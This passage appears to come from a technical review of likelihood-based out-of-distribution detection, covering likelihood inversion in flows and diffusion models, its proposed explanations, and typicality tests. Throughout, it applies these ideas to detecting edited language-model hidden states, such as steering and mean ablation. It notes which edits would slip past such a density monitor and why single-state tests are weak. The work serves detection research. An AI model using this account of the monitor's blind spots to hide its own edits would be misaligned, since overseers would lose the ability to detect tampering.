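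This also accounts for the asymmetry, since the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood even in a model trained on SVHN, where SVHN should score higher. It fits the ImageNet result too, because ImageNet has the largest variance of the datasets and scored below SVHN and CIFAR-10 under its own model. The analysis implies that shrinking the variance of any dataset should raise its likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose. Steering a hidden state towards a component's mean can raise the state's score for the same reason.

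Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) later showed in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* that pixel variance alone can't explain SVHN's lead. They added noise to the SVHN images with a standard deviation of about 0.0064, less than two of the 256 brightness levels, and the images' likelihood fell below that of CIFAR-10. (The paper calls 0.0064 a variance, but the change in pixel variance it reports only fits a standard deviation.) The noise raised SVHN's average pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, compared with 0.06262 for CIFAR-10, so under the simplified formula SVHN's lead should have shrunk by only about 0.3%.

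Lu and colleagues conclude that a second-order expansion is too coarse to describe real images, but their experiment may rule out only the version that ignores correlations between pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 0.06 and a correlation of 0.999. The variance in the direction where one rises and the other falls is then only 0.00006. Noise with variance 0.00004 hardly changes either pixel's variance, but under a Gaussian model it lowers the expected log-likelihood by 0.00004 / (2 × 0.00006) ≈ 0.33 nats in that direction. A thousand such directions would lower it by about 330 nats. A second-order formula with the full covariance matrix can therefore predict a large drop in log-likelihood from faint noise, although nobody seems to have checked whether the predicted drop matches Glow's.

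### Newer models and better fits

The inversion has also been found in a diffusion model, a much more flexible kind of density model than those available in 2018. Ding and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 images, and its likelihoods were higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. They present the result as a histogram without an AUROC, so it shows the direction of the failure but not its exact extent.

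*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger model, a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. It scored images by diffusion loss, which approximates the variational bound on the likelihood. The score was very poor at distinguishing textures from ImageNet images but did reasonably well with the plant and animal photographs in iNaturalist, even though close-up textures probably look less like ImageNet to a person. The model could often reconstruct noised textures accurately despite never having trained on them. It had learned to denoise images in general, so a low loss did not mean that an image resembled its training data.

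A better fit did not reliably improve detection either. Li and colleagues trained Real NVP flows of several sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the lowest held-out likelihood detected these images poorly, but past a certain point, AUROC fell as likelihood improved.

They also give a one-dimensional example in which a wrong model separates real from foreign points better than the correct one. Real points follow a bell curve centred at 0, and foreign points follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the real points gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the real points very poorly, but it gives higher likelihood to points further left, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. The wrong model does better only because its centre happens to be shifted away from the foreign data, so the example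 does not show how to build a detector.

Lu and colleagues found the same pattern within a single dataset. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood under several kinds of model, and images with smooth backgrounds and little detail consistently ranked highest. The rankings from a diffusion model and an improved PixelCNN had a correlation of 0.89. The PixelCNN's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with how small each image became under JPEG compression.

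Even a perfect model might give simple photographs higher density, so this preference need not be an error. To test whether it comes from simple images in the training data, they trained new models on only the training image with the lowest likelihood, which was the same busy picture for three different model families. The new Glow still ranked the test images much as the original did, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training. For iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels one after another, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.96. These models can't have learned that simple pictures are common, because they were trained on only one complicated picture.

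The improved PixelCNN was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.13. It seemed to rank images by how closely they resembled the single training picture. Glow's ranking before training had a correlation of 0.48 with its final ranking, compared with 0.03 for iGPT. Glow's preference therefore seems to come partly from its design, and iGPT's from training.

### The images with the highest density

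In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the images that diffusion models give the highest likelihood. They ran an ordinary sampler from pure noise down to a chosen noise level, then finished denoising without the random noise that the sampler normally adds at each step. If the data were Gaussian, this would produce the most probable clean image given the partly denoised one. For real images it is only an approximation, but it produced images with far higher likelihoods than ordinary sampling did. The values below are again in bits per dimension, and they can be negative because densities can exceed 1.

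| Diffusion model | Ordinary samples | Best high-density setting |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for likelihood | 4.17 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces, 256 × 256 pixels | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 pixels | 0.77 | −1.15 |

The high-density images were nearly blank when the random noise stopped early, at a high noise level. They looked like cartoons when it stopped at moderate levels and were blurry when it stopped at low levels. None of the training datasets contained cartoons.

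Karczewski and colleagues also blurred 192 real faces at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more, so likelihood does not measure how realistic an image is. Across the original and blurred faces, images that compressed to smaller PNG files tended to have higher log-likelihood, with a correlation of 97%. Blurring probably accounts for much of this correlation, because it changes both quantities.

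### High density without samples

Density models also generate data, so it is puzzling that a model can give house numbers much higher density than photographs and yet not generate house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow produced good samples of the kind of images it had trained on, and in practice, samples from CIFAR-10 models don't include house numbers. Karczewski and colleagues likewise report that ordinary samplers never return their high-density images. On CIFAR-10, the best high-density setting averaged 0.24 bits per dimension, about eight standard deviations below the average of 4.17 for ordinary samples.

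In high dimension, a region can have very high density and still produce almost no samples if its volume is small enough. By contrast, about 8% of samples from a one-dimensional standard bell curve fall within 0.1 of zero, where its density is highest.

Suppose house numbers have e^2,290 times the density of typical CIFAR-10 photographs, in line with the gap measured for Glow. They can be rare among the model's samples only if they occupy a region smaller than that of the photographs by an even larger factor. Such a difference in volume is possible because, in 3,072 dimensions, a box with sides 47% as long as another's has a volume smaller by about that factor. The typical-set account of inversion starts from this trade-off between density and volume.

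The trade-off shows that a model can assign high density to house numbers and still almost never generate them, but it doesn't explain why their density is high. Training raises the likelihood of photographs and includes no house numbers. An explanation must account for why house numbers end up with higher density than the photographs but almost none of the probability.

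## Explanations of the failure and the corrections they suggest

Researchers have proposed six main explanations for likelihood inversion, and most of them suggest a correction. The evidence comes almost entirely from images. Activation vectors have no pixels and no standard compressor, so extending most of these explanations to activations relies on inference.

### Simple inputs and background statistics

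Simpler images also tend to get higher likelihoods when whole datasets are compared. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) scored a dozen datasets with a Glow flow trained on CIFAR-10. Three grey-scale datasets with large black backgrounds ranked just below plain-coloured images in likelihood. They then simplified images of random pixels by averaging blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew.

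To measure complexity, they used L(x), the size of an image after lossless compression, in bits per pixel value. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between L and log-likelihood was stronger than −0.9. Their corrected score subtracts the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, in the same units:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S marks an image as out-of-distribution. The house-number images in SVHN have high likelihoods, but they also compress well, so the two effects largely cancel. With S, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 rose from 0.083 to 0.950 against SVHN and from 0.621 to 0.863 against celebrity faces.

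S is a likelihood ratio because a compressor implicitly assigns higher probability to images it encodes in fewer bits. Zhang and Wischik point out that the compressor serves as Bishop's unknown foreign density.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the compressor with a second density model. They train it on copies of the real data in which they have randomly changed, typically, 10% to 20% of the values. The changes destroy the specific content but leave background statistics, such as the amount of black in an image. Suppose each input consists of an independent background part and content part, and both models fit the background equally well. The background then cancels in the difference

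ln p(x) − ln p_background(x)

which leaves only the content. In a PixelCNN trained on clothing, log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels. The ratio raised the AUROC against handwritten digits from 0.089 to 0.994.

Ren and colleagues also found the problem in bacterial DNA. They trained a model on 250-letter fragments from known classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of G and C, a background statistic of genomes. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. The gain is smaller than for images, but it shows that background statistics can also distort likelihoods in other kinds of data.

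Both corrections can worsen detection where plain likelihood works. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, tried them on a flow trained on the house numbers in SVHN. The flow's plain likelihood detects CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.987. The compression score lowered this to 0.771 and the background ratio to 0.302. A calculation in *Resultant* (2024) suggests why the ratio fails here. The ratio widens the average gap between real and foreign inputs only if the background model gives foreign inputs the higher average log-likelihood. Photographs are more complex than house numbers, so a background model probably gives them a lower one, and subtracting that lower value makes the photographs look more normal.

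For hidden states, a background model is easy to build by fitting a density to real states with added noise. For a single Gaussian, this only requires adding the noise variance σ² to the variance in every direction. Along a direction with variance V, the ratio multiplies both the penalty for an edit and the ordinary variation by σ²/(V + σ²). With σ² = 1, this factor is 0.2 for V = 4 and 0.99 for V = 0.01, so the ratio gives more weight to directions in which real states hardly vary. That should make edits that break a tight correlation easier to detect and edits along high-variance directions harder to detect, but this is inferred from the formula, not from a test on edited states.

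### Flows learn local pixel correlations

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) explains through the coupling layers why a flow trained only on clothing gives high density to digits. Large log-scales raise the volume term, but they also push the output away from the origin, which lowers the base density. A layer avoids this drop if its shift cancels most of the part it transforms, which requires predicting that part accurately from the other part. The likelihood is therefore high whenever the layers predict well.

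Many coupling layers split an image's pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each pixel to be predicted has visible neighbours of nearly the same colour, which makes it easy to predict well. A network that learns to copy neighbouring pixels on pictures of shoes can do so equally well on pictures of digits. Copying works best on large patches of a single colour, which may be why simple images score so high.

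Kirichenko and colleagues then stopped the layers from relying on neighbouring pixels by having each layer predict the top half of the image from the bottom half, or the reverse. The first layer of a three-layer flow predicted poorly, as expected. But the next two reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits, which the flow had never seen. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used it to reconstruct the top half. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling-layer co-adaptation.

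They also prove that the training objective cannot rule out such solutions. For any bounded density and any finite set of foreign points, there is another density that matches it on every training point and is as high as you like on the foreign points. Both have the same training likelihood, so the choice between them depends on the model's design and the training procedure.

Their corrections make prediction harder. One uses a cyclic split, in which information about a part of the image has to pass through several layers before it can help predict that part. The other narrows the scale and shift networks to a bottleneck of a few dozen values. Both gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits, but neither fully worked for celebrity faces, which still scored slightly lower than house numbers.

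Fitting the flow to features instead of pixels helped more. Kirichenko and colleagues ran the images through EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted a flow to the resulting 1,792-entry vectors. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.06 on pixels to 0.73 on these vectors, and against celebrity faces it rose from 0.56 to more than 0.999. The vectors have more than half as many entries as the images, so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels. At an AUROC of 0.73, the scores for CIFAR-10 and SVHN still overlap a lot, even though photographs of animals and house numbers have little in common.

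The details of this explanation apply only to coupling flows, but PixelCNNs and diffusion models show the same inversion. A looser version may apply to them too, since a PixelCNN also predicts pixels from nearby ones and a diffusion model can use nearby pixels to remove noise.

The coordinates of a hidden state have no neighbours, but they are correlated, and a coupling layer predicts half of them from the other half. Co-adaptation doesn't depend on pixels. A flow fitted to hidden states could therefore learn to predict the coordinates of almost any vector, edited or not. One can check whether this happens by comparing how accurately each layer's shift predicts edited and held-out states. If the accuracy is the same, a bottleneck is worth trying. The bottlenecks that worked on clothing images were 10 to 100 units wide, much narrower than the hidden layers of 1,024 units suggested earlier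 for 4,096-dimensional states.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Likelihood can also fail when the fitted density is exactly right. Suppose x follows a standard normal distribution. Its density is about 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.24 at x = −1, so 0 looks more normal. Now describe the same points by y = exp(x). The density of y is the density of x divided by the slope of the exponential, which here equals y itself:

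- x = 0 becomes y = 1, with density 0.40 / 1 = 0.40
- x = −1 becomes y ≈ 0.37, with density 0.24 / 0.37 ≈ 0.66

The order has flipped, although every y corresponds to exactly one x and no information has been lost.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether a point counts as an anomaly should not depend on the choice of coordinates. But they prove that, under mild conditions, changing a single coordinate is enough to give every point any density you choose. Another change of coordinates makes the density uniform, so that it can't rank points. With two or more coordinates, a change can also swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. A flow that maps data perfectly to a standard normal distribution may therefore place an outlier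 anywhere in it, which is another reason not to use the base density alone as a score.

The correction is again a ratio, because a change of coordinates multiplies any two densities at a point by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. If the background in the example is a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, the ratio is 2.0 at x = 0 and about 1.4 at x = −1, whether computed from x or from y. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that choosing a background amounts to guessing where anomalies will lie, but the guess is then explicit. Bishop's rule implicitly relies on the same kind of guess, with a uniform background in whatever coordinates are in use.

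Their proofs don't explain why simple images in particular score so high. They show that likelihood scores are misleading in some coordinate systems, but not that pixel values are one of those systems.

This explanation applies directly to activations, because the mathematics is the same for any continuous vector. Suppose standardised states follow a standard normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions, where a typical state has length 64, and an edit halves the length of such a state. In ordinary coordinates, the edit raises the state's log-density by (64² − 32²)/2 = 1,536 nats. If we describe states by their length and direction instead, the log-density gains a term 4,095 · ln(length), which the edit lowers by about 2,838 nats. The state's log-density then falls by about 1,302 nats overall, so the edit that made the state look much more normal in ordinary coordinates now makes it look much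 less normal.

Neither description is obviously right. Llama rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, which is a reason to treat length separately from direction. Le Lan and Dinh's result means that no amount of data could settle the choice between the two without some assumption about the anomalies.

### Entropy

The entropy of a distribution is the average of −ln q over its own samples, where q is its density. It is high for distributions that spread widely. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use it to split the average log-likelihood of a dataset into two parts. If the data follow a distribution Q and the fitted model is P_θ, then

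E_Q[ln p_θ(x)] = −D(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

H(Q) is the entropy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model fits the data. It is zero for a perfect fit and positive otherwise.

In the earlier example of a narrow foreign distribution, the model fits the foreign points badly, with a divergence of 1.81 nats, but their entropy is 2.30 nats lower than that of the real points. Their average log-likelihood is therefore about 0.5 nats higher, even though the model fits the real points perfectly. House numbers plausibly have much lower entropy than varied photographs, so the same could happen with images. But Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, and entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

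This also helps explain why likelihood ratios often work. The entropy of the incoming data appears in the average log-likelihood under both models, so it cancels when we subtract one average from the other.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, instead raise the entropy of inputs that look unfamiliar. They store the vectors that a pretrained image classifier produces for the training images, then find the highest cosine similarity λ between a new image's vector and any stored one. They add random noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the image, so less familiar images get more noise, and score the noisy image with a flow. With α = 0.4, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.026 to 0.992.

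Most of the method's performance comes from the classifier. The similarity λ had an AUROC of 0.995 without the flow. The method also reached 0.994 when Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, which shows that the flow was mostly measuring how much noise they had added. They do not claim that their method beats similarity alone.

In a further test, they replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated the datasets only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. Scoring with a flow trained on SVHN raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. But the flow's likelihood without any added noise had an AUROC above 0.99 on the same three dataset pairs, so combining a good likelihood with a mediocre similarity made detection much worse.

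The entropy formula does apply to activations, and what it implies depends on the kind of edit. Adding the same steering vector to every state moves the distribution without changing its spread, so its entropy stays the same. Let P be the distribution of real states and Q the distribution after the shift. The entropies cancel, and the average log-likelihood changes by

E_Q[ln p_θ] − E_P[ln p_θ] = D(P ‖ P_θ) − D(Q ‖ P_θ)

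If the model fits the real states perfectly, the first term is zero, and the change can't be positive. With an imperfect model, the average can rise by at most D(P ‖ P_θ), the misfit on real states. So if a fixed steering vector raises the average log-likelihood, the density model must be wrong somewhere. This holds only if the states being edited come from the distribution the model was fitted to. States from prompts on a single topic are a narrower group, so shifting them could raise their average even under a perfect model.

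A likelihood score is much riskier for edits that pull states together than for a fixed steering vector. The strongest setting that Shafran and colleagues tried moves every state 80% of the way towards a fixed mean, which multiplies every distance between states by 0.2. In 4,096 dimensions this lowers the entropy by 4,096 × ln 5 ≈ 6,592 nats. If real states follow a standard normal distribution and the edit moves them towards its centre, their average log-likelihood rises by about 1,966 nats, even under a perfect model.

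### High density with very little probability

Kamkari and colleagues connect the trade-off between density and volume to intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data vary locally.

Consider a model in 100 dimensions with two separate round Gaussian components. The main one has standard deviation 1 and nearly all the probability. The other has standard deviation 0.5 and one millionth of the probability. Relative to the main component, the log-density at a typical point of the small one changes by

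100 · ln 2 − ln 1,000,000 ≈ 69.3 − 13.8 ≈ 55 nats

Only one sample in a million comes from the small component, yet its typical density is about e⁵⁵ times as high.

Low intrinsic dimension has the same effect. Suppose the small component is as wide as the main one in 90 directions but only a thousandth as wide in the other ten, so its points have a lower intrinsic dimension. This adds 10 · ln 1,000 ≈ 69.1 nats to their log-density, almost exactly as much as halving the spread in all 100 directions. This explains the one-way pattern in the image experiments. A model can give simple images high density while assigning them almost no probability. To give high density to images that vary in more directions, it would have to assign them much more probability, and it would then generate them.

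The correction flags an input if either its log-likelihood or the model's local intrinsic dimension at that input is low. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues compute the matrix of derivatives of the map from base vectors to data. Each singular value of this matrix measures how much the map stretches one direction, and the number of singular values above a threshold is the estimated dimension. They set the threshold by matching a simpler estimate based on the nearest neighbours of training points. For a diffusion model, they make many slightly noisy copies of the input and count the independent directions in which the model pushes them back.

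They compared the methods on the same pretrained flows:

| Real and foreign data | Likelihood | Compression score | Background ratio | Paired thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10, celebrity faces | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
| Clothing, digits | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
| Digits, clothing | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

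The gains in the first three rows are large, but the comparison favors the paired thresholds because, for each false-alarm rate, the evaluation uses the pair that detects the most foreign inputs. One option is to ignore dimension, so the method is guaranteed at least to tie with plain likelihood, as it does in the last two rows. Someone who has to set both thresholds without foreign examples may do worse.

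For activations, the clearest counterpart is a collapsed mixture component, which sharing one noise matrix across all components helps prevent. Flows and diffusion models have no such built-in limit. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to images, so the same effect seems likely in activations, though this is still an inference. Checking a flow for this effect requires computing a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of derivatives for each state, which is slow but feasible for a few thousand edited states.

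### The model may simply be wrong there

If no CIFAR-10 image, such as a photograph of a frog, is also a picture of a house number, then the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at every house number, and a perfect model would give house numbers a log-likelihood of minus infinity. According to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from Zhang and Wischik) concluded in 2021 that poor model fit is the most likely cause of the failure. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that it may be part of the problem.

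Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere. They also distrust intuitions about overlap in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Their reply seems weak for house numbers, because with so little noise the true density at those images would be positive but extremely small, not higher than at the photographs.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) raises a different objection, that a failure of the likelihood test doesn't prove the model itself is badly wrong. Another test, applied to the same kinds of model, worked well on the standard image comparisons. A correct ranking doesn't prove that the density is correct either, since the paper reports that some energy-based models, another family of density models, rank outliers correctly even though their densities at foreign inputs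 can be inaccurate.

A flow can fit badly because its base distribution has the wrong shape. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, fitted flows to two separate clusters in the plane and scored foreign points in the gap between them. With a single Gaussian as the base, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for real points and −4.87 for foreign ones. With a base of two Gaussians, the foreign average fell to −40.11. For Glow trained on pictures of trousers and sneakers, the same change lowered the average log-likelihood of digits from −1,372 to −2,680. Separate clusters can't fully explain the failure, though, because flows trained only on trousers or only on sneakers still gave digits high likelihood.

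This correction applies to hidden states more directly than the others do. Hidden states also form clusters, and k-means can assign each state to a component of the base before training, as Kamoi and Kobayashi did with some of their images. The correction should help most with edits that move a state from one cluster towards another, because a flow with a single Gaussian base may leave a strip of high density connecting the two clusters. This is a prediction, but the two-cluster experiment supports it.

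Another option is to train the model to give high likelihood to one dataset and low likelihood to another. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with flows, which then separated the two datasets clearly. The flows were therefore flexible enough to tell the datasets apart, but ordinary training had not led them to do so. However, a flow trained to give low likelihood to celebrity faces still gave images of house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 photographs. By analogy, a density model trained to give low likelihood to some steering vectors might not do the same for new ones.

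### Replacing likelihood with the shape of the path

Some researchers replace the likelihood with other information from the same model. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this to detect mispronounced sounds in recordings of children reading. They took a speech generator trained by flow matching and followed its velocity field backwards from each recording to noise. Because the training paths are straight lines, they expected correctly pronounced sounds to follow straighter paths. One of their scores measures how closely the movement so far points towards the path's end point. Another divides the straight-line distance between the path's ends by its length.

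The direction score alone was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.516, compared with 0.641 for likelihood. It did better only when Cao and colleagues compared its values under two conditions, such as two different contexts for the generator. It then reached 0.738, and likelihood 0.668. A specialised speech-recognition method scored 0.915. These results support comparing each input with a reference more than replacing likelihood.

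For edited hidden states, the natural reference is the original state. Path scores also take little compute, because they need no derivatives of the velocity. But they could be uninformative for standardised activations. If the activations follow a standard normal distribution exactly, a perfectly trained flow moves every state straight towards the origin until its distance from the origin has fallen by about 29%, and then back to where it began. The straight-line distance between the ends is zero for both real and edited states, so the ratio can't distinguish them. Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, but their path scores need checking against held-out states before anyone relies on them.

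### Which explanations can hold together

Three of these explanations describe related properties. Data that vary in few directions tend to have low entropy, and low-entropy data compress well, so the three are hard to separate with experiments on simple images. Kirichenko and colleagues add a reason why the high density falls on foreign images rather than elsewhere. Kamkari and colleagues call their account complementary to Kirichenko's, because it shows how density can be high on foreign images without the model generating them. Coordinate dependence is a mathematical fact and is compatible with all of these explanations.

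The explanations mainly disagree about whether inversion requires a faulty model. Zhang and colleagues say it does, at least for datasets that don't overlap, while Le Lan and Dinh show that it can happen without one, as does the entropy argument. Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the cause because foreign images also scored higher than samples the model had generated. A model's density is by definition correct for its own samples, so poor fit cannot cause that inversion.

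These views are closer than they look. Suppose a model matches the real distribution perfectly except that it puts one millionth of its probability on house numbers. Its average log-likelihood on real photographs is only about 0.000001 nats below the best possible value, but its density at house numbers can still be enormous. Training would do almost nothing to remove this error, and no held-out set would reveal it. Such errors may also explain why better-fitting models have not reliably been better detectors.

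For edited activations, one can test which explanation holds by applying the edit to samples from the density model and comparing their average score before and after. If the score rises, the edit itself moves states toward higher density, for example by pulling them together, and a better fit won't help. If the edit raises the average score of real states but not of samples, the density model fits real states poorly, and a different base distribution or a better-fitting model is worth trying.

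## Typicality tests

A detector that flags only low likelihoods will pass any edit that moves a state towards higher density, however strange the result. A typicality test compares a state's log-likelihood with the values that real states usually get, and flags the state if its log-likelihood is much higher or much lower.

### The typical set of a Gaussian

Suppose real hidden states follow a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions. The squared length of a sample is the sum of 4,096 squared coordinates, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum therefore has mean 4,096 and standard deviation √8,192 ≈ 90.5, which makes the length about 64, with a standard deviation of 0.7. About 99.5% of samples have lengths between 62 and 66, so they lie in a thin shell around the centre.

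The density is highest at the centre, where there are no samples. Samples have an average log-likelihood of −5,812 nats, with a standard deviation of about 45. The mean vector has a log-likelihood of −3,764 nats, which is 2,048 nats, or about 45 standard deviations, above that average.

Samples rarely fall near the centre, where density is highest, because so little of the volume is there. A vector of length 60 has e²⁴⁸ times the density of a vector of length 64, but a thin shell of radius 60 has e⁻²⁶⁴ times the volume of an equally thin shell of radius 64. A sample is therefore about 12 million times less likely to have a length near 60 than near 64.

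Researchers often remove the information in a hidden state by replacing the state with the average over many inputs, an edit called mean ablation. In the Gaussian example, this average is exactly at the centre, where the likelihood is highest. Under the low-density rule, it would therefore count as more realistic than every real state, although it is unlike any of them.

The typical set gives a precise meaning to "unlike any sample". Let H be the distribution's entropy, its average −ln p. A state x is typical, within a tolerance ε, if

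|−ln p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the standard Gaussian, this reduces to ½ |‖x‖² − 4,096| ≤ ε. With ε = 90 nats, or two standard deviations, the typical set is the shell of vectors with lengths between 62.6 and 65.4, and it contains about 95% of samples.

The textbook definition averages −ln p over a sequence of independent draws. As the sequence grows, this average converges to H, so a long sequence is almost always typical. In high dimensions, a single point can be treated like such a sequence if its log-likelihood is a sum over many independent coordinates, as it is here but may not be for real hidden states.

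### A test for batches

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed the typical set as an explanation for the inversion they had reported in 2018. On this view, house numbers lie in a dense region outside the typical set of the CIFAR-10 model, which is why the model never generates them. The test they built on this idea takes a batch of M inputs and assumes that all of them are real or all are foreign:

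1. Compute −ln p for every training input. The average, Ĥ, serves as the estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw K batches of M inputs from a held-out set, with replacement. For each batch, compute the gap |average of −ln p − Ĥ|.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these K gaps.
4. Compute the same gap for the new batch, and reject the batch if its gap exceeds the threshold.

The bootstrap is a standard technique for estimating how much a statistic varies by drawing repeated samples from one dataset. Nalisnick and colleagues used K = 50 batches and found that more made little difference. Because the gap is an absolute value, the test rejects batches whose likelihood is either too high or too low.

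The table shows the share of foreign batches that the test rejected. It rejected at most 5% of real batches.

| Model and training data | Foreign data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | House numbers | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
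| Glow, clothing | Digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Variational autoencoder, clothing | Letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With ten images per batch, the typicality test completely solves the best-known case of inversion. An ordinary t-test on the log-likelihoods, which checks whether two averages differ, did about as well, rejecting 44% of pairs of house-number images compared with 42% for the typicality test. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using batches and checking for likelihoods both above and below the average, and little comes from the bootstrap.

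The test misses foreign data whose average likelihood matches that of real data. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs came closer to Ĥ than held-out faces did, so any threshold that rejected the photographs would have rejected the faces too. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of even 150-image batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs.

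The PixelCNN trained on clothing gave letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing. Nalisnick and colleagues could still detect the letters because the average gradient of the log-likelihood was different for letters than for clothing. A test based on this gradient rejected 36% of pairs of letters and every batch of ten. On digits, it rejected only 27% of batches of ten, while the typicality test rejected all of them.

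If the model overfits, computing Ĥ from training inputs can let foreign batches pass the test. In the 2018 experiments, Glow's training photographs had log-likelihoods about 166 nats higher on average than its held-out ones. The threshold then has to exceed 166 nats for real batches to pass, so a foreign batch can pass even when it scores more than 300 nats above the held-out average. Computing Ĥ from a second held-out set avoids this.

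### Why a single hidden state is the hard case

Averaging log-likelihoods over a batch reduces the noise without shrinking a consistent shift caused by an edit. If log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of s across real states, their average over M independent states has a standard deviation of s/√M.

In the Gaussian example, adding a steering vector of length 3 lowers the log-likelihood by 4.5 nats on average, a tenth of the 45-nat standard deviation. A typicality test on a single state, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would reject barely more than 1% of edited states. Averaging the log-likelihood over 1,600 edited states reduces the standard deviation to 1.1 nats, and a test on that average, with the same false-alarm rate, would reject about 92% of such batches.

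*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* derives a bound that separates this noise from errors in the model. For a batch of M real inputs,

P(the batch is not typical) · ε² ≤ D² + V/M

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the model, and V is the variance of the log-likelihood among real inputs. A better model lowers D, and a larger batch lowers the last term. In the Gaussian example V is 2,048, so with a single state, even a perfect model needs a tolerance of at least 45 nats for the bound to be informative.

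A researcher who steers a whole text has hundreds of edited states, but they are not independent draws. Tokens in one text share a topic, a style and a format, and each hidden state depends on the tokens before it. If the log-likelihoods of any two tokens in a text have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(s²/M) · (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

For 500 tokens, s = 45 nats and a correlation of just ρ = 0.05, the standard deviation of the average is 10.3 nats. It would be 2.0 nats if the tokens were independent, so the 500 tokens carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. A longer text hardly helps, because the standard deviation cannot fall below s√ρ, or about 10 nats.

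If the bootstrap ignores this dependence and draws tokens from many different texts, the threshold in this example will be about 5 nats, and the test will reject roughly 61% of unedited texts. The bootstrap should instead draw whole held-out texts, cut to the length of the edited one. The threshold then rises to about 27 nats, so detecting a shift of 4.5 nats requires many texts.

### How widely real likelihoods spread

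The 45-nat figure is for a Gaussian, and the log-likelihoods of real data can spread far more widely. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) measured this spread for photographs by training a diffusion-style network that outputs the log-likelihood directly. The network scored 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while an estimate based on denoising errors took more than three hours.

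They scored greyscale ImageNet photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, which have 4,096 values each, the same number as a hidden state in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The log-likelihoods of the test photographs spanned about 32,400 nats. A Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with one long tail, fitted them well, with a standard deviation of about 3,800 nats. That is about 85 times the standard deviation of log-likelihoods under a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions.

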